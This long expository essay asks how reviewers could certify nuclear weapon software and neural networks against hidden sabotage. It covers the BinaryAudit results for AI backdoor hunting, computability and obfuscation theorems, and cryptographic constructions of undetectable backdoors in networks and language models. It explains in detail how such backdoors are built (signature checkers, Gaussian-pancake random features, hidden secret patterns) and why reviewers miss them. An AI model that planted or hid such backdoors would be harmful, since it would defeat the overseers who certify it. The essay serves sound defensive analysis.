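In 2026 the software company Quesma published BinaryAudit, a test of whether AI agents can find backdoors in object code (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*). The researchers took open source network programs, added backdoors by hand, and compiled the programs without the names that help people read object code. The agents had tools that translate machine instructions back into rough C. In most tasks they had to say whether a program contained a backdoor and, if so, which function it was in.

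The best model in these first results, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49 percent of the tasks. On clean programs, the models falsely reported a problem 28 percent of the time.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It listed the outside functions that each part of the server used, noticed that one part could run system commands, and traced this ability to the backdoor. In another program, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right function and saw that it ran a command, but classified this as a normal feature. It had not checked the source of the command, a message that anyone on the network could send. The researchers called this backdoor embarrassingly obvious, but its similarity to a legitimate feature was enough to hide it.

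Later results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* cover 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 percent of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17 percent of clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46 percent and raised no false alarms. Without that setting, the same model found only 9 percent, so the amount of computation used in the search may matter as much as the choice of model.

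If the chance of a backdoor is 1 percent before the search, an alarm from Gemini 3.1 Pro raises it to about 2.8 percent and a clean result lowers it to about 0.6 percent, so neither result would do much to settle whether a backdoor exists. GPT-5.2 Codex's alarms look far more reliable, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so a false-alarm rate of several percent could easily go unseen.

These models apparently did not beat skilled people. Grabowski and colleagues say that a skilled human could spot the backdoors relatively easily, but they tested no one on the same programs. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones are considerably better at programming, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can find now.

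False alarms would matter less in a nuclear review than in commercial software. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001 percent, because a company that scans thousands of mostly clean programs would otherwise be overwhelmed by false reports. A weapon review covers few programs, so its reviewers could investigate every alarm. They would also have the source code, which AI models read much more easily than object code.

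The reviewers would have to run the model on their own computers to keep the code secret. They should also assume that a saboteur can test the hidden function against any public model and revise it until the model misses it. This would be harder with a private model, or one released after the developers finished the program.

### What the tests imply for a nuclear review

| Test | Length of the code | Did reviewers expect planted code? | Could it pass for an accident or normal feature? | Result |
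|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's search, early 1970s | A large system | Yes | Unknown | Not found |
| Rice University class | About 2,000 lines | Yes | Sometimes | Each pair found about five in six |
| Hired web developers | A small application | They looked for flaws, not sabotage | Yes | None of 30 found all seven flaws |
| BinaryAudit | Object code, often with hundreds or thousands of functions | They knew it was possible | Sometimes | Best model found 49 percent |
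| Air Force cross-check analysis | Critical parts should be small | They assume it is possible | Yes, if the saboteur is careful | No published rate |

A well-funded review of a small weapon program should do better than the Rice students did. Its reviewers can spend months on the code instead of one week between other classes, and they can use tools that catch mismatched definitions and similar errors. The manual's coding rules also eliminate many hiding places. However, the students already knew the unaltered program, an advantage weapon reviewers have only when they examine an update to software they have reviewed before.

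Anderson and colleagues doubt that people can verify a large system by reading or testing it after it is built, but think they can verify a small one designed to be checked. Their example is a device that adds two 72-bit numbers, which has 2¹⁴⁴ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test. If the designers build it from 72 one-bit adders, each adder receives only two digits and a carry, which gives eight possible inputs. Reviewers can then test every adder completely with 72 × 8 = 576 checks, and confirm separately that the adders are connected correctly. Much of the benefit of short code depends on this kind of structure, because 2,000 tangled lines can be harder to verify than 10,000 lines of simple, separate parts.

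Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things, and a disguise that fools one competent reviewer may well fool the next. If one hidden function in ten is disguised so well that no team would recognize it, the detection rate cannot exceed 90 percent, no matter how many teams the Air Force hires.

The saboteurs in these tests also had few resources. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest had three months and competed for a $1,000 prize, and the Rice students had two weeks. A foreign intelligence service could spend years on one function and have its own experts try to find it before planting it. The tests therefore leave out both the strongest reviewers and the strongest attackers, and there is no good way to calculate which omission affects the results more.

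The Air Force could measure how often its reviewers find hidden functions by planting some in copies of real weapon software and giving the copies to cleared reviewers who do not know which are clean. If the reviewers found all of 30 planted functions, the Air Force could be 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than about one in ten of that kind. To show with the same confidence that they would miss fewer than one in a hundred, the reviewers would have to find all of about 300. Writing that many convincing examples would be expensive, and the collection would be very useful to a saboteur if it leaked.

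## Theorems about programs: what reading the code can and cannot settle

A detection rate depends on the reviewer's skill and on how well the saboteur has hidden the code, and both can improve. Mathematicians have also proved limits that apply to every reviewer, however skilled. The oldest of these results do little to prevent certification, although they appear to rule it out. Later results from cryptography are a more serious obstacle, both for ordinary programs and for neural networks.

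### No method can judge every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as "never sends a launch signal without authorization". No tool can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has such a property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none has. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. For example, a tool can always find out whether a program contains an "if" statement.

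Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, reached a similar conclusion about virus detectors in 1984. Suppose that someone has a perfect detector, which reads any program and correctly reports whether it spreads copies of itself. Cohen's argument is to write a new program that:

1. runs the detector on its own code;
2. stops if the detector reports a virus;
3. spreads if the detector reports that the program is safe.

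The program does nothing if the detector reports a virus and spreads if the detector reports that it is safe, so the report is wrong either way. A perfect virus detector therefore cannot exist. The program can obtain its own code with the self-reproducing trick that Thompson used in his compiler. If we replace "spreads" with "launches without authorization", the same argument rules out a perfect sabotage detector.

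### Why a certifier can live with this

Rice's and Cohen's theorems concern methods that must give the right answer for every program. A certifier has an easier job because she can approve the programs she can show are safe and refuse the rest. She will sometimes refuse a harmless program, but neither theorem rules out a method that makes such mistakes. She could refuse Cohen's own program without working out what it would do, because a weapon program has no legitimate reason to run a sabotage detector on itself before deciding how to act.

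She can also replace a question about a program's behaviour with a stricter rule about its text. She can require every call to the launch routine to come directly after the authorization check, and forbid any other way of reaching the routine, instead of asking whether it could ever run without authorization. A tool can always determine whether a program follows that rule. Some safe programs would break it, such as one that makes the check much earlier and remembers the result, and their developers would have to rewrite them.

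Several of the Air Force's design rules work this way. The ban on unused code is harder to enforce, because whether a statement can ever run depends on the program's behaviour.

A certifier who rejected every program would never approve a hidden function, but would leave the Air Force with no software. The method is useful only if developers can write programs that do the job and are simple enough to approve. That is realistic for a small launch check and much less so for a modern operating system.

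The theorems also assume that programs can use unlimited memory. Every real component has a fixed amount, so it has a finite number of states, and a reviewer could in principle check each one. This is practical only for very small components, because each added bit of memory doubles the work, as each added bit of input does. Checking every state of a larger component would still settle the question, but it may take too long to be feasible. Cryptographers can build programs for which every other method is infeasible too.

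### Obfuscation

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it works as before but nobody can understand how. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) adds that the new program should run about as efficiently as the old one. Software companies have used crude methods for decades, often to stop customers from modifying games. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) compares these methods to the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, because people regularly break them. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain whose developers fund research on better methods.

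Cryptographers wanted a method that they could prove secure. The ideal was "virtual black-box" obfuscation, in which a person who has the obfuscated code can learn nothing from it except what they could learn by running it on inputs of their choice. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. A simplified version of their argument uses two programs that share two long secret numbers, *a* and *b*:

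- P outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and otherwise outputs 0.
- Q takes another program as its input, runs that program on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b*.

Anyone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can run Q on P's code and get a 1, which shows that P does not always return 0. Someone who can only send inputs to the programs cannot learn this, because they have almost no chance of guessing *a* and will see P return 0 every time.

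Barak and his colleagues showed that certain specially built programs must reveal something, but their result does not imply that a reviewer can understand a particular obfuscated program or find a backdoor in it.

The same researchers proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to any two programs, P₀ and P₁, that have the same size and give the same output for every input. An obfuscator O meets the standard if no feasible test T can tell which of the two it started from:

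|Pr[T(O(P₀)) = 1] − Pr[T(O(P₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The number ε must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows. Breaking the obfuscation takes an attacker roughly 2^λ steps, and cryptographers usually choose a λ of 100 or more.

Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that an efficient obfuscator O meeting this modest-sounding standard hides as much as any other efficient method could. Suppose another such method M conceals a fact about the program P. M(P) behaves exactly as P does, so once P is padded to the same length as M(P), nobody can tell O(P) from O(M(P)). Applying O to M(P) cannot reveal that fact, so O(P) must conceal it too.

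### A branch that may or may not open

Kalavasis and colleagues designed their backdoor for neural networks, but its central part works in any program. It needs a pseudorandom generator, G, which stretches a random 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string. A generator is secure if no feasible test can tell its output from 256 truly random bits.

Suppose that a supplier writes a program to check launch authorizations and adds a branch: if G(*x*) = *r*, skip the check. Here *x* is a 128-bit part of the input that normally has no effect on the decision, and *r* is a 256-bit string stored in the program. Three versions of the program are important:

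| Version | Stored string *r* | Can any input open the branch? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | There is no branch |
| Dead | 256 random bits | Almost certainly not |
| Live | G(*s*), for a secret seed *s* | Yes, the input *x* = *s* |

The branch in Dead is almost certainly useless because there are too few seeds. G has only 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. The probability that a random string has a matching seed is therefore at most

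2¹²⁸ ÷ 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸,

or about three in 10³⁹.

A reviewer who reads the source code of either Dead or Live will see the branch. She cannot tell which version she has, because that would require distinguishing G's output from random bits. But she can refuse the program without knowing, because nobody authorized a branch that skips the check.

If the supplier delivers only an obfuscated program, she can no longer see the branch. The proof that she cannot distinguish Clean from Live goes through Dead, which nobody ever has to deliver:

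1. **Clean and Dead look alike.** They give the same output for every input, except in the very unlikely event that the random string has a matching seed. The supplier can pad Clean with useless instructions to make the sizes equal. Indistinguishability obfuscation then guarantees that no feasible test can tell the obfuscated versions apart.
2. **Dead and Live look alike.** They differ only in *r*. Suppose that a reviewer had a test that could tell their obfuscated versions apart. Anyone could then use it to break the generator: take a 256-bit string of unknown origin, store it as *r*, obfuscate the program and run the test. The result would show whether the string came from G. If G is secure, no such test exists.
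3. **Clean and Live therefore look alike.** For any feasible test, the difference between how often it flags Clean and how often it flags Live is at most

ε_O + 2⁻¹²⁸ + ε_G,

where ε_O and ε_G are the negligible amounts by which a test could succeed against the obfuscator and the generator.

If a team of reviewers wrongly flags 5 percent of clean programs obfuscated in this way, it will also flag 5 percent of the backdoored ones. So if the chance of a backdoor was 1 percent before the review, it is still 1 percent afterwards, whatever the team reports. The proof covers every feasible method, including disassemblers, AI reviewers and future techniques.

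The checks in the Air Force manual would not find the backdoor either. An independent rebuild would start from the obfuscated source, so it would match the delivered program. Coverage testing would find no unexecuted statements, because the obfuscator outputs a circuit whose logic gates all operate on every input. The backdoor is computationally undetectable. A reviewer with unlimited computing power could try every seed, but a 128-bit seed has far too many possible values to search in practice.

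Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the saboteur needs a pseudorandom generator rather than just any hard puzzle. Suppose a branch opened for anyone who solved a large logical formula, which has a solution in Live and none in Dead. Researchers believe that no efficient method solves all such formulas, but an inspector only has to deal with the one in front of her. If the saboteur always used the same formula, a test with the solution built in would detect the backdoor every time. Rice's theorem likewise doesn't stop a certifier from settling a particular program, because a problem that no method can solve in every case can still be easy in one. With a pseudorandom generator, the inspector can't count on an easy case, because almost every seed produces a hard one.

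The full design also requires a valid digital signature on the rest of the input, so someone who sees one triggering input cannot use it to make others. The XZ Utils backdoor had a similar protection.

Reviewers who cannot find a backdoor in advance may also be unable to recognize its trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game. The attacker alters a program so that it gives a different answer for one randomly chosen trigger but almost always behaves as before. The defender receives either the original program with an ordinary input or the altered program with the trigger, and has to say which. The paper proves that no efficient defender can do this reliably for programs in general, under cryptographic assumptions that include the existence of efficient indistinguishability obfuscation.

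The proof relies on programs whose answers look random, so a defender cannot tell when an answer is wrong. But people can often establish the right answer to a launch check independently, for example from a separate record of who authorized the launch. A monitor with access to that record could stop a launch that the sabotaged program had allowed, even without finding the backdoor.

### Whether anyone can do this in 2026

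For more than a decade after 2001, nobody knew how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator for all programs. Sanjam Garg and five colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013. It depended on new mathematical tools called multilinear maps, and attacks broke several of the early versions. The obfuscated programs were also enormous. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), in one line of constructions their size initially grew as *s*^10.92, where *s* is the size of the original formula, and later work reduced this to *s*⁵. At *s*⁵, a formula ten times longer still produces an obfuscated program 100,000 times larger.

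In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai settled the main theoretical question with a construction that is secure if a few well-studied problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A large quantum computer could solve one of these problems, which involves bilinear maps, and *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) reports that no construction from comparably well-founded assumptions is known to resist quantum attacks. A reviewer could therefore keep a copy of an obfuscated program and examine it once such a computer existed, but the weapon might have been in service for years by then.

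The remaining obstacle is that these constructions take too long to run. Buterin puts their running time somewhere above λ¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ when λ is 100. In a later article he says that running one would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also calls such constructions "far from practical".

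Two newer approaches give up some theoretical assurance to reduce the computation required. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces the most computationally demanding part of the standard design with matrix multiplication, and bases its security on a newer assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, calls the resulting running time "planetary" instead of "galactic", and judges it still infeasible. PSE, a research group that works on Ethereum, planned to obfuscate programs with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026, but the hidden branch needs 128 bits for its trigger alone.

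The other approach, local mixing, adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different groups that do the same thing. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls it a "wild and risky bet", because no proof links its security to a recognized hard problem. Confidence in it would have to come from years of failed attacks, as it did for ordinary ciphers, though its designers hope AI can shorten the process.

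Nobody can yet obfuscate a realistic weapon program with a proof of security, so the hidden-branch result describes a possible future attack more than a current one. Recent progress in witness encryption, a related field, shows how quickly that could change. Witness encryption locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a stated puzzle can read it. It is less powerful than indistinguishability obfuscation and was long just as impractical. In *Praxis*, Tse, Vanjani and Vesely (2026) describe a version that encrypts in seconds on a laptop and produces a 7.88 GiB file. They estimate that a construction from earlier in 2026 would have needed more than 100 billion GiB for the same task.

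*Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups* (2026) describes how to combine witness encryption with a second tool to obfuscate programs that reject every input. The condition on the branch in Dead is almost certainly such a program, since no input satisfies it. A saboteur with both tools could therefore hide whether the condition on a branch can ever be met. Reviewers would still see an unreadable block and could ask why it was there. *Praxis* makes only one of the two tools practical.

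All these guarantees depend on certain problems staying hard, and researchers are now using AI to test whether they will. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) discusses findings about lattices that Anthropic made with AI and published in November. One is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, but the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use. The findings do not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice cryptography. A real breakthrough in attacking lattice problems could expose functions hidden with lattice-based obfuscation, but it could also weaken encryption that protects weapon systems.

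Cryptographers want obfuscation that nobody can ever break, but a saboteur may not need a proof of security. A cruder method that survives a few months of review might be enough. Reviewers would have a reasonable chance of breaking it, since people do break such methods, but the work could take up most of the time they had for everything else.

### The right to refuse unreadable code

In theory, program code can hide a function as well as a network's weights can. But a certifier of ordinary software can protect herself by insisting on a version she can read. If she cannot tell clean obfuscated programs from backdoored ones, she can refuse both and keep the backdoor out. The honest supplier then has to deliver readable code, which it almost certainly already has. The Air Force's provision that source code "should" be intelligible serves this purpose, but it is not mandatory.

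Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest companies would obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets and private training data, which would give a dishonest company an easy excuse to do the same. In weapon work, the supplier could give reviewers the readable source in confidence. If the delivered version had to be obfuscated, perhaps in case an enemy captured the weapon, the supplier could record the obfuscator's random choices. The reviewers could then use those choices to obfuscate the source they had read and compare the result with the delivered version bit for bit.

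Readable code can still contain an unexplained number, and some legitimate code looks much like the hidden branch. A password check, for example, often scrambles what the user types and compares the result with a stored value. Reviewers can see the comparison but cannot tell from the stored value who knows a matching password.

This problem arose with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published as a standard in 2006. The standard included two fixed points on a mathematical curve without adequately explaining where they came from. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number that let them predict the generator's output. Nobody could tell from the published algorithm whether anyone had this number. The institute withdrew the generator in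 2014, after press reports that the National Security Agency had deliberately weakened it.

The certifier must therefore be able to refuse unexplained data as well as unreadable instructions. Cryptographers often derive constants from a public source such as the digits of π, which leaves the designer little freedom to choose a convenient value. If *r* in the hidden branch were the first 256 bits of π, the supplier could hardly have arranged for it to match a secret seed. For a password or key that must stay secret, reviewers need a trustworthy record of who generated it and who has seen it.

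Readable code gives reviewers a fair chance of finding sabotage, but they can still miss it, since code can be both clear and misleading, as Åkesson's 66 lines are. A certifier of a neural network usually doesn't have that chance. Even an honest developer has no readable version of a trained network to hand over, so a certifier who refused everything she couldn't read would have to refuse nearly every network.

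## Theorems about networks: backdoors that inspecting the weights cannot reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some kinds of network, no feasible test can separate backdoored networks from clean ones if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Such a test would have let a certifier refuse backdoored networks without having to understand their weights.

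"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a customer who pays a contractor to train a network, such as a bank that wants to sort loan applications. The customer could also be a program office buying a radar classifier. The customer can measure the network's accuracy on examples that the contractor has never seen, but a dishonest contractor can pass this check and still keep a secret way to change the network's answer.

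### What "undetectable" means

The definition involves three procedures:

- *Train* takes examples and random numbers and produces a clean network, h.
- *Backdoor* takes the same examples and produces a backdoored network, h̃, along with a secret key.
- *Activate* takes an input and the key, and changes the input slightly so that h̃ reverses its answer.

The trigger is therefore a small change that the owner of the key can make to almost any input, not one fixed value. The backdoor is computationally undetectable with respect to *Train* if every feasible test T satisfies

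|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h̃) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligible. The guarantee can be black-box or white-box, depending on the kind of inspection that T may use.

An undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy on ordinary inputs practically unchanged, because measuring accuracy is a feasible test. The definition compares the networks a saboteur would deliver with those an honest developer would have produced by a particular training method, so each result is tied to that method. An alteration that is invisible in networks trained one way could be obvious if the training method were different.

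### A backdoor that testing cannot find

The first construction works on any classifier. Like the XZ Utils backdoor, it relies on a digital signature that anyone can check with a public key but only the saboteur can produce. The saboteur reserves part of the input for a signature and one more bit for the answer they want. The altered network checks whether the signature is valid for the rest of the input. If it is, the network outputs the reserved bit. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as the original did.

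With a 512-bit signature, the saboteur has to change at most 513 values. In a photograph with a million pixels, each change could affect only the least significant digit of a pixel's brightness, which nobody would see.

A reviewer who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to notice any difference between the two networks. The weights would not help her forge one, because they contain the public key but not the private one. Watching somebody else use the backdoor would not help either, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

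White-box inspection can still reveal the signature checker. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the attack for image classifiers, using a separate circuit that checks signatures beside the network and overrides its output. A reviewer with the complete design would see this circuit and could reject it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a checker for certain signatures that would fit into a network only four layers deep. They suggest that it would look more like naturally trained weights, but they do not prove that it would escape notice.

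Further training would probably not remove the backdoor. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight would affect the output. On inputs without a valid signature, the checker has no effect on the output, so gradient descent leaves the checker's weights unchanged.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make any network immune to gradient descent, by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight can alter at most one vote, so the output stays the same and gradient descent computes an adjustment of zero for every weight. This makes the tampering easier to detect, because a customer who tried to retrain the network would notice that training had no effect.

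### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction withstands white-box inspection but covers far fewer networks. In a method called random Fourier features, the first layer multiplies the inputs by random numbers that stay fixed, and training sets only the last layer. The network's answer to an input x is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

Each g is a list of random numbers, one for each input value, and g·x is the sum of the input values after each is multiplied by its number. Each b is a random offset, and the w's are the trained weights.

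The saboteur first chooses a secret shift, s. They then draw the random numbers so that g·s is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 2.5 or −1.5, for every list g. Adding s to the input therefore adds a half-integer inside every cosine. The whole-number part has no effect, because the cosine repeats, and the remaining half reverses the sign. For example, if the value inside is 0.10 and the shift adds 0.5,

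cos(2π · 0.10) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π · 0.60) = −0.81.

The table shows this for a network with three cosines, whose trained weights are 2, 1 and −1:

| Weight | Value inside | Cosine | Shift adds | New value | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.31 | 2.5 | 2.80 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −1.5 | −0.55 | −0.95 |

The weighted total is 0.36 before the shift and −0.36 after it, so the classifier's answer flips. The saboteur does not need to know the trained weights, because every term changes sign regardless of its weight. The answer might not flip for an input whose total is extremely close to zero, since g·s is only approximately a half-integer. The proof assumes that training avoids such cases.

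The saboteur's random numbers also have to look like those of an honest developer, who draws them from the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Viewed one at a time, the saboteur's numbers follow nearly the same curve. The pattern appears only when a reviewer combines the numbers in each list in the proportions given by s, because the results then cluster at half-integers instead of spreading out smoothly. Plotted as points, the lists form thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. A reviewer who knew s could confirm the backdoor immediately, but without it she would have to find the right direction among an enormous number of possibilities.

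Telling the pancakes from ordinary Gaussian numbers is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers have proved that anyone who could solve it efficiently could also use a quantum computer to solve lattice problems they believe are hard, such as estimating the shortest distance between two points of a lattice. A test for the backdoor would have the same consequence, because someone could take lists of unknown origin, train a last layer on top of them in the normal way, and run the test on the finished network to learn whether the lists were pancakes or ordinary Gaussian numbers.

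The saboteur runs the correct training program on the correct data and tampers only with the source of random numbers. A contractor could therefore prove to the program office that it had carried out the agreed training exactly, and the network would still contain the backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers. An independent rebuild could fail too, as it did with Thompson's compiler, because reviewers who reused the developers' random numbers would get an identical network with the same backdoor.

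The result also makes it harder to certify that a network resists adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer. Even if developers train the last layer by a method that prevents such examples, a saboteur can produce a network that no feasible test can distinguish from theirs, but in which nearly every input can be changed slightly to get a wrong answer. A certifier who examines only the finished network would have to approve both networks or reject both.

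This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. Anyone who sees the same input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get s, then use it on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive if someone later trained the whole network, including the first layer.

They outline a similar backdoor for networks with a single random layer of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero when its sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The saboteur makes the random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting this extra variation is a problem called sparse PCA. It is hard if, as researchers believe, nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, which is like a moderately large group of mutual friends hidden in a huge, random web of friendships.

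### An implementation with ordinary software

The 2022 proof came without working code. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues at the National Security Agency's Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research and Old Dominion University supplied it in September 2026, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They needed only Python and two standard numerical libraries.

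Their main network had 64 inputs and 1,200 cosines, and the secret shift changed 10 of the inputs. It classified 68.8 percent of ordinary cases correctly, compared with 68.4 percent for a clean network. The shift reversed 86.9 percent of the main network's answers, fewer than the theorem guarantees, because a setting let g·s differ from a half-integer by as much as 0.1. When Collins and colleagues reduced this limit to 0.001, the shift reversed 99.8 percent of the answers.

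Collins and colleagues then ran six tests for differences between backdoored and clean networks. Three examined the first layer's random numbers. Two of these compared the numbers with the Gaussian curve, and the third checked the whole table for unusual structure. The other three compared the networks' outputs. None showed a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The researchers repeated one test of each kind at ten combinations of network size and key size and again found no difference.

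This is good evidence that a competent programmer could build the backdoor, but only weak evidence that a reviewer could not find it. To check whether their tests were sensitive, Collins and colleagues applied them to pairs of clean networks and again found no difference. That suggests the tests raise few false alarms, but it is little evidence of what they would catch. A better check would be to run them on a network with a crude backdoor that they ought to detect.

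A search for this particular kind of backdoor might well succeed at such a small size, because there are only about 150 billion ways to choose 10 inputs out of 64, few enough for a computer to try them all. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the sizes for convenience and that nothing shows that the underlying problem is hard at that scale.

They cite the proof of hardness from earlier work rather than trying to reproduce it. They also left out reviewers who choose each query in light of earlier answers, further training of the backdoored network, and a defence that adds noise to the inputs. They do point out that the saboteur runs a practical risk, because each use adds the same shift and someone who kept a log of the inputs might notice the repetition.

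### Whether the key gives its owner an advantage

An undetectable backdoor is of little use to its owner if an attacker without the key can do just as well. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the 2022 work did not examine this possibility. Many networks have adversarial examples that anyone with the weights can compute. In the Fourier-feature network, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, an attacker can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to the cryptographers Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

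The results of Collins and colleagues support the same conclusion. Replacing the secret shift with a random one still reversed 48.9 percent of the answers. If different random shifts act independently, an attacker without the key would need only about two attempts on average to reverse an answer.

The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still stands, but if anyone can easily reverse the clean network's answers, that network is hardly safer than the backdoored one, and a certifier should probably refuse both. The objection may understate the value of the key, because Bogdanov and colleagues compare its owner with an attacker who has all the weights. An enemy might not be able to get the weights, but the key works even for someone who has never seen the network.

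### A backdoor that unlimited computing power barely reveals

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor of their own that gives its owner a provable advantage and is statistically undetectable. It works in networks with many layers, subject to three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the inputs by fixed Gaussian random numbers, and has fewer outputs than inputs.
2. The later layers stretch or shrink the distance between any two points only within set limits.
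3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The second constraint excludes most ordinary classifiers, which reduce many values to a few categories. It allows networks that turn an image into a long list of numbers for another program to classify.

The saboteur picks a secret pattern, z, made up of +1s and −1s, and draws each row of the first layer so that its weights, multiplied by the matching entries of z, sum to almost zero. Adding z to an input then barely changes the first layer's outputs, or anything that later layers calculate from them. In a network with a million inputs, adding a random pattern of +1s and −1s instead would typically change each first-layer output by about 1,000.

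The Fourier-feature backdoor lets a small change to the input reverse the answer, whereas this one makes distant inputs look alike to the network, which limits what a saboteur could do with it. In the radar example, the owner could not pass off a missile as a harmless object unless the two readings differed by the secret pattern or a multiple of it, which is unlikely because the pattern resembles random static. The backdoor would be more useful against a network meant to detect changes, such as one that checks images for alterations.

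The guarantee of undetectability uses total variation distance, which is the largest advantage that any test can have in telling two populations apart, however much computation it uses. If the first layer has n inputs and m outputs, the distance between backdoored and clean networks is of order √(m/n). With a million inputs and 100 outputs, that is

√(100 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.01,

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean networks could therefore flag at most about 6 percent of backdoored ones. If the chance of a backdoor was 1 percent before the test, a flag would raise it to about 1.2 percent, and a clean result would lower it to about 0.99 percent.

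A simple test achieves an advantage of roughly 0.01, which cryptographers would not call negligible. The test adds up the squares of the first-layer weights. Forcing each row to cancel against z removes a little of the row's variation, so the sum is slightly lower on average in a backdoored network. In the example, the expected sum is 100 million, with a standard deviation of about 14,000, and the backdoor lowers it by 100, which is too little to notice in a single network. Reviewers would have to average the sum over about 20,000 networks, each with its own backdoor, before the difference was as large as one standard deviation of that average.

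The guarantee is much weaker for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their method on a standard collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing, using a first layer with 784 inputs and 256 outputs. For that layer √(m/n) is 0.57, so the guarantee rules out very little. The backdoor would lower the sum of squares by about 0.4 standard deviations, so even this simple test would do noticeably better than guessing. Bogdanov and colleagues present the demonstration as a proof of concept and leave the exact distance for later work.

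The network performed reasonably well. A simple classifier using its output identified about 89 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear methods. The classifier's accuracy fell to 86.5 percent after the brightness range was compressed to make room for the secret pattern.

The owner's advantage depends on a lattice assumption. If it holds, nobody without z can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close together. In tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the secret pattern produced outputs hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that three search algorithms found. But these patterns cancelled much more precisely than the statistical theorem allows. A reviewer with unlimited computing power could detect them, and Bogdanov and colleagues only conjecture that one with realistic computing power could not.

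They also suggest that a developer could use the method to prove ownership of a network, by revealing a pair of inputs that nobody else could have found. Ngo and colleagues propose something similar for signature backdoors. If such ownership marks became common, a saboteur could claim that a secret pattern in the weights was one of them.

### Deep networks and language models

Each white-box result above requires a layer of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. Developers of modern networks usually train every layer, so none of these results covers such networks. Researchers have tried several ways to get around this requirement.

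Kalavasis and colleagues allow any kind of training but require obfuscation afterwards. They convert the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, add the hidden branch, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. Their proof compares the backdoored network with honest networks that have gone through the same obfuscation, so a certifier could again refuse all obfuscated networks, provided she can recognize them.

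For language models, they also need a way to hide the key in natural-looking text, because a word has no least significant digit to alter.

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues took a different approach to language models, building cryptographic functions directly into the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), no feasible search can find the input that triggers this backdoor, even with access to all the weights, but the construction is not fully undetectable. A reviewer might therefore find suspicious machinery in the model without being able to trigger it. That could be enough evidence for a certifier who is free to refuse the model.

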